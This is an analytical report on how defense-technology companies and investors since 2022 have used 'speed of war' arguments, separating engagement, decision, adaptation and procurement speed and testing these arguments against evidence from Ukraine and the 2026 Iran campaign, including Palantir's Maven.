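# Speed-of-war arguments in defense-technology industry advocacy since 2022

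## The companies, the buyer and the vocabulary

The speed-of-war argument is a case for changing how a country buys and controls its weapons. It starts from a forecast that future wars will run at machine speed, a pace set by computers and too fast for a person to follow and approve each step. Its advocates conclude that governments must buy weapons and software faster and put fewer limits on what those weapons may do by themselves. Since 2022 the most active advocates have been young American and European defense companies, firms that sell data software to armed forces, and their investors. They make the case in manifestos, books, op-eds and testimony to Congress. Nearly all of them sell the kind of product they urge governments to buy, or own part of a company that does.

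### The advocates

Anduril is the best known of the startups. Palmer Luckey, Brian Schimpf and Trae Stephens founded it in 2017, and it makes drones, missile engines and radar systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). Thrive Capital and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the $5 billion round. Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026) reported that the company doubled its revenue to $2.2 billion in 2025. Nearly all of that revenue comes from defense contracts, and Anduril still loses money, according to The Economist's *Defence upstarts Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX*.

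Shield AI makes a surveillance drone called the V-BAT and sells Hivemind, software that flies military aircraft without a pilot. Its next aircraft, the X-BAT, is a fighter jet that AI will fly. *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz and Point72 among Shield AI's backers and notes that all the company's end users so far have been governments. The $28.8 billion valuation, from November 2026, was more than double the $12.7 billion that Shield AI (2026) had announced in March.

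Palantir is older and much larger than Anduril. It is a data-platform firm, selling software that combines military data for planning and targeting. Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and others started it in 2003 with about $2 million in early funding from In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence agencies, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Its shares have traded publicly since 2020. Palantir depends less on the Pentagon than Anduril does. In the third quarter of 2026, its sales to American companies ($984 million) passed its sales to the US government ($953 million) for the first time, according to Gerut (2026), *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*.

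Scale AI began by labeling data for training AI models. It prepares training data for the Pentagon and sells the department Donovan, a generative AI tool that helps officers use documents and reports to make decisions. Meta bought 49 percent of the company in June 2025 and hired away its founder, Alexandr Wang (Axios, *Scale AI's Jason Droege*, 2025). Helsing, the group's European member, is a German company that makes an autonomous jet, smaller drones, miniature submarines and the software that runs them. Its latest investors include General Catalyst, Lightspeed and JPMorganChase (Deutscher, *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation*, 2026).

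Most of the money behind the startups is venture capital, which investors put into young companies expecting a few of them to grow very fast within about ten years. Andreessen Horowitz runs a fund for such companies called American Dynamism, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board. Founders Fund, Thiel's firm, led Anduril's June 2025 round, and General Catalyst has invested in both Anduril and Helsing, according to the company-data site Sacra. 8VC is the firm of Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired both the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Critics objected that he was urging the government to adopt military AI faster while investing in AI startups through a venture firm, Innovation Endeavors.

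The roles overlap a good deal. Stephens worked at Palantir, co-founded Anduril and is a partner at Founders Fund, so an op-ed by Stephens comes from both a manufacturer and an investor.

These firms are still small sellers in the market they want to change. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, put the share of procurement dollars going to innovative challengers at 1 to 2 percent. According to The Economist, Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman together had about eight times the 2025 sales of Anduril, Palantir and the rocket company SpaceX combined, yet investors valued the three newcomers at more than three times as much. Those valuations make sense only if sales grow a great deal, which for Anduril means selling more to governments.

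### How the Pentagon buys

The buyer is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The Congressional Research Service divides the process from concept to deployment into three steps: identifying a needed system, budgeting for it, and acquiring it. Acquisition covers contracting, testing and fielding, so in practice a company has to get through five steps.

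Acquisition starts with a requirement, a formal statement of what the forces lack. For major systems, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System long governed this step. Startups complained that it dictated detailed specifications before anyone could build anything, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since abolished it.

Officials then seek funding through a budget system that Robert McNamara introduced as defense secretary in the early 1960s and that the Pentagon still uses in modified form. A passage of Anduril's manifesto, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022), calls it arguably the most influential defense reform ever enacted. Planners write a program's request 18 to 24 months before they can spend the money, according to the online reference PolicyRisk, so the request for 2026 took shape in 2024. Congress then has to approve the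 funds for particular purposes. In budgeting, "procurement" means the account for capital assets such as an F-35 fighter or a Virginia-class submarine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. Research and development has a separate account.

Once it has the money, the department signs a contract. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the company's expenses and adds a profit margin, which suits projects whose cost nobody can estimate but gives the company little reason to hurry. Under a fixed-price contract, the company keeps any savings and covers any overruns. The newcomers mostly prefer fixed prices and pay for early development themselves. Large programs must also pass reviews of whether the technology is ready and the design is fit to produce. Testers must check the system against its specification and try it in realistic conditions before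 units receive it in quantity, with training and spare parts.

A startup can do well at the beginning of this sequence and still go bankrupt in the middle. Suppose a company demonstrates a good drone in the spring of 2026, on a small research contract, and the officers who watched want a thousand of them. The 2026 budget has no money for them, because the drone did not exist when that budget was drafted in 2024, and the 2027 request is already finished. The company has to pay its engineers for about two years while it waits for a production contract that may never come. The industry calls this gap between prototype and production the "valley of death". A product that gets across it can become a "program of record", with its own continuing funding. Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting and command system, which now runs on Palantir's software, gained that status in March 2026, eight years after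 Google employees protested against their company's part in the project.

An other transaction agreement is the main way around the valley of death between prototype and production. It is a US contract type, first used by NASA in the 1950s, that is exempt from the usual contracting regulations and the Competition in Contracting Act. It is quicker to sign and subject to less oversight, and the two sides can negotiate everything, including who owns the data and the intellectual property. For a long time the Pentagon used these agreements only for research and prototypes, so they helped companies reach the prototype stage sooner but did not get them into production.

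In 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened an office in Silicon Valley, now the Defense Innovation Unit, to sign deals with technology firms in months instead of years. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist there, found a passage of fewer than 150 words in the 2016 defense authorization act that let the Pentagon move a successful prototype agreement straight into production. The unit combined this authority with a pitching process in which it describes a problem and companies respond with short papers, slides and demonstrations. Because that process counts as a competition, the production deal doesn't require another.

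The Pentagon's use of these agreements grew from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, worth about $18 billion. Follow-on production was about $2.2 billion of the 2024 total, so most of the money still did not go toward finished products in quantity. Scale AI holds one of the production agreements. Harris (2026), who runs the company's defense business, explains in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* that any part of the department can order any Scale product through it without a new competition. He presents this as the agreement's main attraction. The $500 million is a ceiling on orders, not money spent.

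The same features that make the agreements quick also remove checks. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Obama and encouraged the agreements' use in some cases, warns of corruption and of loosely written contracts that leave the government unable to hold a company to its promises. The department's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon did not know how many agreements it had signed, what they were worth, or which had gone from prototype to production. Congress's auditors found in September 2025 that the data was still poor. Hegseth has nonetheless made the agreements a preferred method for buying software.

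### Kill chain, decision loop and human control

The military vocabulary is easiest to learn from an older weapon, the Phalanx. It is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, which the US Navy had fielded by 1978 to shoot down missiles aimed at its ships. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 meters a second, so if the ship's radar first picks it up ten kilometers away, the crew has a little over half a minute before it hits.

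The kill chain is the series of steps that has to fit into that time, which are finding, identifying, tracking, choosing, striking and assessing a target. The Phalanx does all of this in one machine. Its radar detects an object, whose speed and course mark it as an incoming missile. The radar follows the missile, the computer ranks it above a slower contact, the gun fires, and the radar checks whether anything is still flying. Elsewhere the chain runs through many people and computers, and the delay may have little to do with the weapon. In his 2020 book *The Kill Chain*, Christian Brose, now Anduril's chief strategy officer, described how service members worked across a dozen chat windows and retyped information from one machine into another.

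The advocates' other favorite diagram is the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. On the ship, observing means seeing the radar contact, and orienting means working out whether it is a missile or perhaps an airliner off course. Then someone or something decides and acts. Unlike a kill chain, which concerns one target, Boyd's loop describes a contest in which each side's action changes what the other has to observe. Whoever goes around the loop faster can leave the opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. But Boyd also put great weight on orienting, and a crew that mistakes an airliner for a missile gains nothing by deciding quickly.

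Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a weapon. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force, so a sailor would have to confirm every missile before a ship's gun fired at it. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself and the sailor can only watch and intervene. With a human out of the loop, the sailor can do neither. *AI: Seek and Destroy* (Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli, 2026) matches these phrases to the semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous categories in a 2023 US Defense Department policy. The line between "in" and "on" is sharp on paper but can blur during an attack. If five missiles arrive within the same half minute, a sailor who has to approve each shot may do little more than press the button five times.

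An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition covers a Phalanx in automatic mode and the Mark 60 CAPTOR, a seabed mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine. Carrer and colleagues object that a definition this wide groups such devices with AI systems that classify people and vehicles and estimate which are targets. They have a point, since the label doesn't reflect how much the crew has decided in advance. A captain who switches on a Phalanx knows roughly what it will shoot at and where, while a commander who sends a drone to look for vehicles across a whole district knows much less.

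Two further terms describe what might happen when many such systems fight. A flash war is a conflict that starts or escalates through interacting automated systems before people can stop it. The idea is modeled on stock-market flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. The term began as a warning, and the American defense analyst Paul Scharre did the most to spread it. Hyperwar, a term from 2017, means war in which AI makes most decisions and human decision time nearly disappears. It describes a pace of fighting rather than an accident, so writers can present it as a danger or a goal.

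### Why 2022

The main ideas predated 2022. Schmidt had praised the Defense Innovation Unit's use of other transaction agreements before a House committee in 2018, and Brose's book had come out in 2020. But Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the startups an example to point to, a large war between industrial armies that involved drones and commercial software and was in the news every day.

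Investors also became more interested in defense. When Anduril began in 2017, defense "was not a category that attracted significant venture investment", Schimpf said in DFJ Growth's *Anduril Raises $5B Series H Funding Round*. The company was worth about $4.7 billion in June 2021, $8.5 billion in December 2022 and $61 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. The war can't explain all of that increase, because investors were also paying more for almost anything with AI in it in those years.

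In June 2022 Anduril published *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, a manifesto of some 7,000 words on how the United States should buy weapons. Stephens (2022) published a short version under the same title on the military affairs site War on the Rocks on June 6. It opens with the words "As war rages in Europe". Schimpf (2023) cited the manifesto in written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, arguing that tinkering with the existing acquisition system would not succeed.

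## What companies and investors mean by speed

Companies and investors use "speed" to mean at least four different things, which take anywhere from seconds to decades. Evidence about one often can't support claims about the others.

### Four kinds of speed

Engagement speed is the time from detecting a target to striking it. It usually ranges from seconds to minutes, and the computer's own steps take milliseconds. Christian Brose of Anduril said in a New York Times interview, Douthat and Brose's *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* (2026), that an air defense system has to identify a threat, assign a weapon and defeat it within seconds, too fast for a person to keep up.

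Decision speed is the time a headquarters takes to understand a situation, plan and give orders, typically hours to weeks. To plan a major operation, staff officers need data such as the locations of possible targets, unit readiness, transport timetables and bridge load limits, which are stored in computer systems that don't work together. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, officers spend hundreds of hours collecting this data before they analyze any of it. Five hundred hours would take ten officers one week if each worked fifty hours.

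Adaptation speed is the time it takes to change a weapon, its software or a tactic after the enemy changes theirs. In Ukraine this takes days to months. Brose said that no company had sent Ukraine a product that worked perfectly on arrival, and that one that did work might stop working a week or a couple of months later.

Procurement speed is the time from stating a military need to having the product in use, and it runs from months to decades. In George and Schimpf's *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (2025), an interview that Andreessen Horowitz published, Schimpf said that a new missile takes about 12 years from concept to fielding and that the F-35 fighter took 25. He said Anduril's first product, a camera and radar system for watching the border, had a prototype in about three months and reached full scale in about two and a half years.

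These speeds affect one another only loosely. If the Pentagon cut a missile program from twelve years to two, a ship's crew might get a better defensive system ten years sooner, but they would have no more time to react to a missile already in the air. Adaptation depends more directly on procurement. An engineer can rewrite a drone's software overnight and still be unable to send the update to the front because the contract doesn't cover the change or a security office hasn't approved it.

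Only engagement speed can be machine speed in the strict sense. Even if software drafts a campaign plan in one minute, the staff can still take a day to read and approve it.

### The manifesto and the 2023 hearings

Anduril's 2022 manifesto, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, is mostly about procurement speed. Acquisition Talk lists its five recommendations, none of which concerns how much control a person keeps over a weapon. The first is that the Pentagon should put software first, which includes giving software companies the lead role on large programs. The second is that it should choose winners by how their products perform and award them real contracts, and the third is that it should let vendors keep more of the rights to their data and code on small programs. The last two are that it should loosen contracting timelines so that companies survive the valley of death, and make better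 use of existing programs.

Anduril explained its reason for hurry in a passage on Robert McNamara, who created the Pentagon's budget system. McNamara thought weapons technology had become fairly stable by the 1960s and the Soviet Union was unlikely to spring a technological surprise. Under those conditions, a slow, predictable system did little harm. Anduril contrasted this with today's Pentagon leaders, who worry that China can compete on technology. The argument depends on how quickly a rival introduces new weapons, so it would hold even if combat were no faster than in 1944.

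Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, had visited Ukraine in February 2023 and made more use of the war there. His *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* (Sankar, 2023), from April, begins with procurement speed. He told the senators that Kyiv had cut the time it took to adopt new battlefield software from years and months to weeks and days. He then turned to decision speed, saying that AI lets military leaders decide faster and with more confidence. His later warning that "time is not on our side" referred to the race with China and other rivals to develop AI. He concluded that the Pentagon must give up contracting methods designed for hardware.

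The passage about commanders adds little to that conclusion. If Ukraine did shorten adoption from years to weeks and benefited, the example supports faster buying whether or not commanders decide faster. Sankar's American example has even less to do with combat tempo. He praised Army Vantage, a data system that runs on Palantir software, for saving billions of dollars through better reviews of funds the Army had committed but not paid out, and for helping commanders notice soldiers at risk of harming themselves. He also mentioned that commanders had used it during crises in the Middle East and Europe.

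His remedies covered adaptation as well as procurement. He wanted more "field-to-learn" programs like Maven, in which troops use an early version of a tool while developers keep improving it. He also asked for wider use of other transaction agreements and a quicker Authority to Operate, the security approval that software needs to run on a military network. He was cautious about human control, saying that the best technology must "augment rather than replace" human intelligence.

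According to TIME, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that the country that integrates new technology into warfighting most rapidly and effectively "wins". He was talking about the speed of adoption, which is measured in months and years. "Effectively" matters too, since an army can adopt a bad tool very quickly. Wang asked the Pentagon to centralize its data for training AI models and to improve its workforce's skills, neither of which has much to do with the pace of a battle.

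In his September statement to the House subcommittee, *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence*, Schimpf (2023) called for producing the right weapons "at speed and scale", by which he meant manufacturing and contracting. Anduril aimed to produce cheap autonomous systems in quantity within 18 to 24 months. Schimpf said Congress had largely solved the problem of getting new companies a first research or prototype contract, but they still lacked production orders. He argued for autonomy as a way to save labor. An older drone that people pilot and monitor by hand needs a crew of a dozen, and software could reverse that ratio so that one person runs many drones. He did not predict wars at machine speed or complain that human approval slows weapons down.

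### The Senate forum

Wang and Alex Karp of Palantir both submitted statements to a Senate forum on AI and national security on December 6, 2023. Wang's example of slowness is a good example of a real delay, but only in budgeting. He explained in *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2023) that OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, after the Pentagon had settled its request for fiscal year 2024, so the request contained no money specifically for large language models.

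Wang also argued that the Pentagon collects more data than people can analyze in real time. He cited a public estimate by the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that the agency would need over 8 million imagery analysts by 2027 to process all its imagery. Software that sorts images for a person to check would help with this shortage of analysts, which is a different problem from having too little time to make a decision.

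Wang also urged Congress to require testing of AI before deployment, with stricter tests for riskier uses. He wrote that nearly every other Pentagon system goes through testing and evaluation, while AI had no equivalent. Scale sells such testing, so the proposal served the company's interests. But it would also add a step to the process, which is hard to reconcile with any general claim that rules make the United States slow.

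Karp wrote in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Karp, 2023) that software already lets American officers and leaders make decisions at a speed and scale far beyond their adversaries, and lets the country "learn, adapt, and act at an unmatched pace". His claim covers both decision speed and adaptation speed. He warned that the country could lose this lead through neglect, which would weaken deterrence and possibly lead to defeat in a great-power war.

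Karp's solution was for Congress to change procurement by requiring the Pentagon to buy commercial AI software whenever a suitable product exists, and to buy software from companies whose main expertise is software. Palantir would benefit from both rules. For startups stuck in security accreditation, he suggested giving the slowest and most expensive tasks to established firms that already hold the necessary authorizations, a group that includes Palantir. Karp rejected a pause in AI development, but he asked the senators to reaffirm the need for human oversight in national security.

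### One interview, line by line

Speed has all four meanings in the Andreessen Horowitz interview of January 2025, which makes it the best text for seeing how the meaning changes. The interviewer, David George, is a general partner at the firm and thanked Schimpf at the end "as your investor". The table lists Schimpf's main statements in the order he made them.

| What Schimpf said | Which speed he meant | Time scale |
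|---|---|---|
| AI can take over mechanical sorting of data and leave people with better context for "wildly better decision-making". | Decision speed, although he promised better decisions more than quicker ones | None given |
| Drones sent to take an airfield could find threats, ask a person whether to engage, and move "at a much faster pace". | Engagement speed, with a human in the loop | None given |
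| In Ukraine, software compressed the path from satellite image to approved target. | Engagement speed, shading into decision speed because staff do the work | None given |
| How far to take automation after that is a matter of policy, degree and scope. | None | None |
| A unit under attack by several drones has minutes to respond, and often needs three people to do it. | Engagement speed | Minutes |
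| There is no choice about automating this, because "the timelines are too short". | Engagement speed | Minutes |
| Cost-plus contracts pay companies more when they take longer. | Procurement speed | Years |
| A new missile takes about 12 years, and the timelines "just get longer and longer". | Procurement speed | 12 years |
| China runs hundreds of hypersonic weapon tests a year and the United States runs four. | Adaptation speed, in development and not yet in combat | Days to months between tests |
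| The pace of iteration is probably the biggest factor in long-term success. | Adaptation speed | 20 to 30 years |
| In war games, the United States uses up key munitions in about eight days. | None, since this is about the size of the stockpile | Eight days |
| The Pentagon has ten times as many people who say no as people accountable for delivering. | Procurement speed | Years |

The largest shift comes after the sixth row. In the drone attack, the timelines are too short for people to cope with. About ten minutes later in the conversation, George's questions have led to the missile program, where the timelines are too long. Schimpf never claimed that the drone attack proved anything about contracts, but a listener could still get the impression that both are examples of one large problem, slowness.

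Schimpf wanted the offices that review programs to stop saying no, but he wanted commanders to keep the power to refuse a strike. He called it "crazy" to let AI decide who lives and dies. He described drone defense as a system that identifies threats, suggests responses, and then carries out the response automatically, which could leave a person to choose among the options. But he also said Anduril avoids designs that would rule out more advanced automation later.

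In his drone example, the three operators lose time because one watches a radar, another watches a camera, and the third controls the weapon. Combining their information on one screen would save part of that time while a person still approved the shot, which weakens the case for removing people. The time left for approval would depend on the attack, and a swarm arriving all at once might leave none.

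The munitions figure points to a long war. Schimpf said the United States must prepare for "protracted conflicts" and noted that Russia had needed about two years to retool its industry for war. Brose made a similar point (Douthat and Brose), citing public reports that American forces fired about eight years' worth of Tomahawk production early in the war with Iran. A war can last for years and include fights that last seconds, but the advocates' own evidence for buying more weapons is mostly about how long wars last.

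Asked whether the Pentagon must become a better buyer for Anduril to succeed, Schimpf answered "Not really", because the company would work within whatever system the government presents. Companies rarely admit this when they talk about procurement. He thought the government was hurting itself with its current methods, but he guessed that selling to it was maybe 30 percent worse than selling to a bank or an oil and gas company, and probably not five times worse.

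### Thunderforge and "machine speed"

A government official made prominent use of the phrase "machine speed" in March 2025. On March 5 the Defense Innovation Unit announced that Scale AI would lead Thunderforge, a prototype project to speed up military planning, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The unit's release, quoted in DefenseScoop (2025), described a combination of large language models, simulations and wargames played by AI agents. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to get the tools first. In a statement printed in The Washington Times (2025), Doug Beck, the unit's director, said Thunderforge would improve the forces' ability to plan, adapt and respond to new challenges "at machine speed".

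The planning work itself is much slower than that. Breaking Defense expected the language models mainly to pull important details out of masses of written reports and to draft planning documents for staff officers to review. For example, a planner who has to move a brigade and its ammunition across Europe must now look up which bridges can carry the tanks, which ports have space and which units are ready, often in separate systems. With Thunderforge, software would collect the answers and draft several options for the officers to compare. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon wants to give everyone at headquarters more time to think. That aim is almost the opposite of fighting at a pace no person can follow.

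Bryce Goodman, who led the project at the Defense Innovation Unit, justified it by citing a mismatch between "the speed of modern warfare and our ability to respond". He did not specify which speed. His argument makes sense if he was talking about decision speed, since an enemy could change its campaign within days while American planners need weeks. The speed of drones that arrive within minutes would not support it, because a four-star headquarters doesn't write plans against individual drones.

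A third official use of the word had come six weeks earlier in *DIU and CDAO* (Beck and Plumb, 2025), where Beck and Radha Plumb, of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, wrote about "deploying AI with speed", meaning procurement speed. In Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Wang wrote that "DIU's enhanced speed" would give military leaders the greatest technological advantage, which could refer to the unit's quick contracting or to the quicker planning that the tools should allow. The same announcement described the AI workflows as "always under human oversight".

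### Helsing and the statements of late 2026

Helsing promoted three of the four kinds of speed within about a month in autumn 2026, each through a different product or practice. In October it presented two small interceptor missiles, priced at under $100,000 a shot, for shooting down fast Russian attack drones, along with AI software to organize the intercepts (Sprenger, 2026, *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia’s fast-flying Geran drones*). Seconds and minutes matter here because a faster drone leaves defenders less time to launch.

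Helsing introduced Clarity on November 11 to speed up decisions. dpa-AFX's *Helsing stellt militärische KI-Plattform vor* (2026) describes it as a platform for threat analysis and defense planning, and according to Linnemann's *Clarity* (2026), it is meant to process large amounts of data in the shortest possible time. The software organizes information for an operator to check, and people review the targets, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026). Helsing's pitch emphasized European control of the data as much as speed.

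Helsing responds to slow procurement by developing weapons with investors' money before any government has ordered them. Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* contrasts the few years this takes with the decades that traditional programs often need. Anduril partly funds its development this way too. Self-funding can shorten development, but the company and its investors bear the risk that no government buys the finished weapons.

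In late 2026, American executives were still directing their sharpest criticism at procurement. Gary Steele of Shield AI and Tyler Sweatt of Second Front Systems, which helps companies get software approved for government networks, spoke at a Fortune forum in Detroit on November 17. Even after Hegseth's changes to requirements and contracting, they argued that the Pentagon's "Industrial Age" bureaucracy must adapt to modern warfare. *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’* (Osmonbekov 2026) takes its title from their warning. An October opinion piece in Aviation Week, *The Defense Race Has Shifted From Scale To Speed*, also tied speed to adaptation and procurement, treating it as how quickly companies learn, integrate new technology and deliver it.

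### The argument in five steps

Put together from its various sources, the speed-of-war argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Future wars will run at machine speed.
2. The slower side will lose.
3. Human approval and procurement rules are what make our side slow.
4. So governments must buy weapons and software faster.
5. Governments must also put fewer limits on autonomy.

Premise 3 combines two very different delays. Approving a strike takes seconds or minutes during a fight, while procurement rules delay new weapons by months or years before the fight starts. A country could abolish every procurement rule and still have a sailor press a button for each shot, or it could let its weapons fire by themselves and still wait twelve years for each new one.

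The two conclusions therefore need different support. The conclusion that autonomy should have fewer limits follows from premises 1 and 2 only if both are about engagement speed and human approval is the step that takes too long. The argument for faster buying doesn't need premise 1. Wang argues that rivals adopt new technology quickly and that the slower adopter loses, which could be true even of wars in which a person approves every shot.

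An advocate can repair the link between machine-speed war and faster procurement by adding a premise. If wars will run at machine speed, armed forces will need automated defenses. If ordinary procurement would deliver those defenses only after an enemy had the weapons to exploit the gap, armed forces have a reason to buy faster. Brose's air defense example fits this argument quite well. But the argument justifies hurrying only particular systems, mainly defensive ones, and not planning software or procurement as a whole.

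Arguments for buying faster also tend to become arguments for spending more. Karp noted that the Pentagon's 2024 request put $1.8 billion, about 0.2 percent of the total, toward AI, and asked for 1 percent, or $8.42 billion. Schimpf estimated that products like Anduril's received between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the defense budget and hoped for 2 percent. George told him he was "making a VC-sounding pitch", and both joked about the size of the market. A larger share of the budget doesn't follow from any of the three premises, since a government could buy the same amount sooner, though it may be a good idea for other reasons.

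No company made the whole argument in these texts. Anduril's manifesto and Schimpf's 2023 testimony argued the procurement half of premise 3 and called for faster buying, with the competitive claim of premise 2 as background. Sankar, Wang and Karp made similar arguments, as did a 2023 open letter from investors to the Pentagon and Sankar's later essay *The Defense Reformation*. On autonomy, Sankar and Karp supported human judgment, and Wang asked for more testing. Helsing sells both fast interceptors and a planning tool with human review.

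Anduril came closest to making the full argument in its later interviews. Schimpf said that defense against drones has to be automated, and left the wider limits to policymakers. Palmer Luckey and Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng have addressed lethal decisions by machines more directly. Brose summarized the case for fewer limits, which is that adversaries will take people out of the loop and gain an advantage, and the United States will fall behind if it doesn't follow. He found the debate stale but granted that there was "a degree to which that's real". He would still set a far higher bar for a machine sent to hunt targets than for one shooting down missiles aimed at a base.

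## Whether wars are now fought at machine speed

Parts of war have run at machine speed for about forty years. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note in *Beyond Targeting* that in the 1980s the US military deployed Patriot and Aegis, air defense systems that can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators turn that mode on. Premise 1 is therefore true for missile defense, but there it describes a long-standing capability rather than a future one. The advocates' claim is about wars as a whole, and the best evidence on whether machine speed has spread beyond air defense comes from the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

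### Where seconds decide

Drone defense can be as urgent as missile defense, depending on how early the defenders see the drone. A small attack drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers a kilometer in 36 seconds. A Shahed, the long-range drone that Iran designed and Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, cruises at roughly 185 kilometers an hour. If radar detects one 30 kilometers away, the crew has almost ten minutes, which is plenty of time to approve one shot but maybe not fifty. Placing a radar further forward can therefore give the crew as much extra time as faster software.

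Some drones also steer themselves for the last seconds of flight, because enemy jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. The pilot steers by video until the link fails, often a few hundred meters short of the target, and software then keeps the drone on the target the pilot picked. The last 500 meters take about 18 seconds. A pilot could easily steer for that long if the link still worked, so the software makes up for a lost connection, not for slow human reactions. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which can't be jammed, and the pilot controls those to the end.

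Having software find the target is harder. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged (Livingstone 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, also carried by Air Force Times). The same article cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate dropped below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then.

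The clearest example from the Iran war of a task cut to seconds is warning pilots about threats. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. If he is right, the gain matters, because a crew flying toward a missile battery can't do much with a warning that arrives half an hour late. But since a warning doesn't kill anyone, the example supports automation without supporting fewer limits on weapons.

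An attacker has plenty of time to strike many other targets. The targets struck in Iran included 1,450 in the country's industrial base, according to a White House count that Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A factory stays in place, while a truck carrying a missile launcher may leave within minutes. Military AI currently helps mostly with unknown or moving targets, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The standard process for planning a day of air sorties still takes 72 hours, a timeline that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe as decades old.

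### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was the first large test of Palantir's Maven Smart System. At a Palantir conference in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained how Maven works. According to Klare, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications on one screen, whereas officers previously consulted eight or nine systems. It identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and drafts a course of action, including which munitions to use, that an officer can select with a click. Anthropic's Claude, a large language model added in late 2024, helped generate and rank the target lists.

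The target counts come mostly from the government that ran the campaign. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. Central Command, which oversees US forces in the region, had hit 5,500 by March 11, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the White House announced more than 13,000 after 38 days. These figures imply about 460 targets a day up to March 11 and about 290 a day afterward. The pace was highest at the beginning, when planners still had lists prepared before the war. Axios reported that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was telling Washington that the list was mostly exhausted, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

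In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Palantir's Shyam Sankar cited 2,000 strikes in 48 hours and a daily strike rate more than twice that of prior conflicts of this scale. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, likewise put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. These comparisons are rough because some sources count strikes and others count targets. For Israel's part of the campaign, an Israeli official gave figures of 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Even if the comparisons are accurate, a doubling in 23 years is a big change for a military staff but far smaller than a reduction from days to seconds.

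The claims about time saved are much more dramatic than the target counts. Stanley made two such claims to Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026).

| Claim | Who supplied it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting timelines went "from days into seconds" | Stanley, for the Pentagon | Targeting in general, with no steps specified |
| Synchronizing targeting went from weeks to hours | Stanley, in the same statement | Coordination across Central Command's region |
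| Processes that took hours or days now take seconds | Cooper, quoted by DefenseScoop | Unnamed processes, using unnamed AI tools |
| Hours or days of strike planning shrank to minutes | Albergotti, describing the software | Staff work inside Maven |
| 5,000 targets in a single day | Project Maven, according to Kane and Chaudhry | Volume |
| 30 attempts at a plan instead of perhaps one | Sankar of Palantir, on Fox News | Number of drafts |
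| 20 people did the work of 2,000 | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, on an Army corps in 2022 compared with Iraq in 2003 | Labor |

Stanley's two figures, one in seconds and the other in hours, appear in the same account of the same campaign. The seconds probably refer to one step, such as searching through images, and the hours to getting several headquarters to agree. The figure in hours is more useful for judging how fast a war runs, and it is too slow to count as machine speed.

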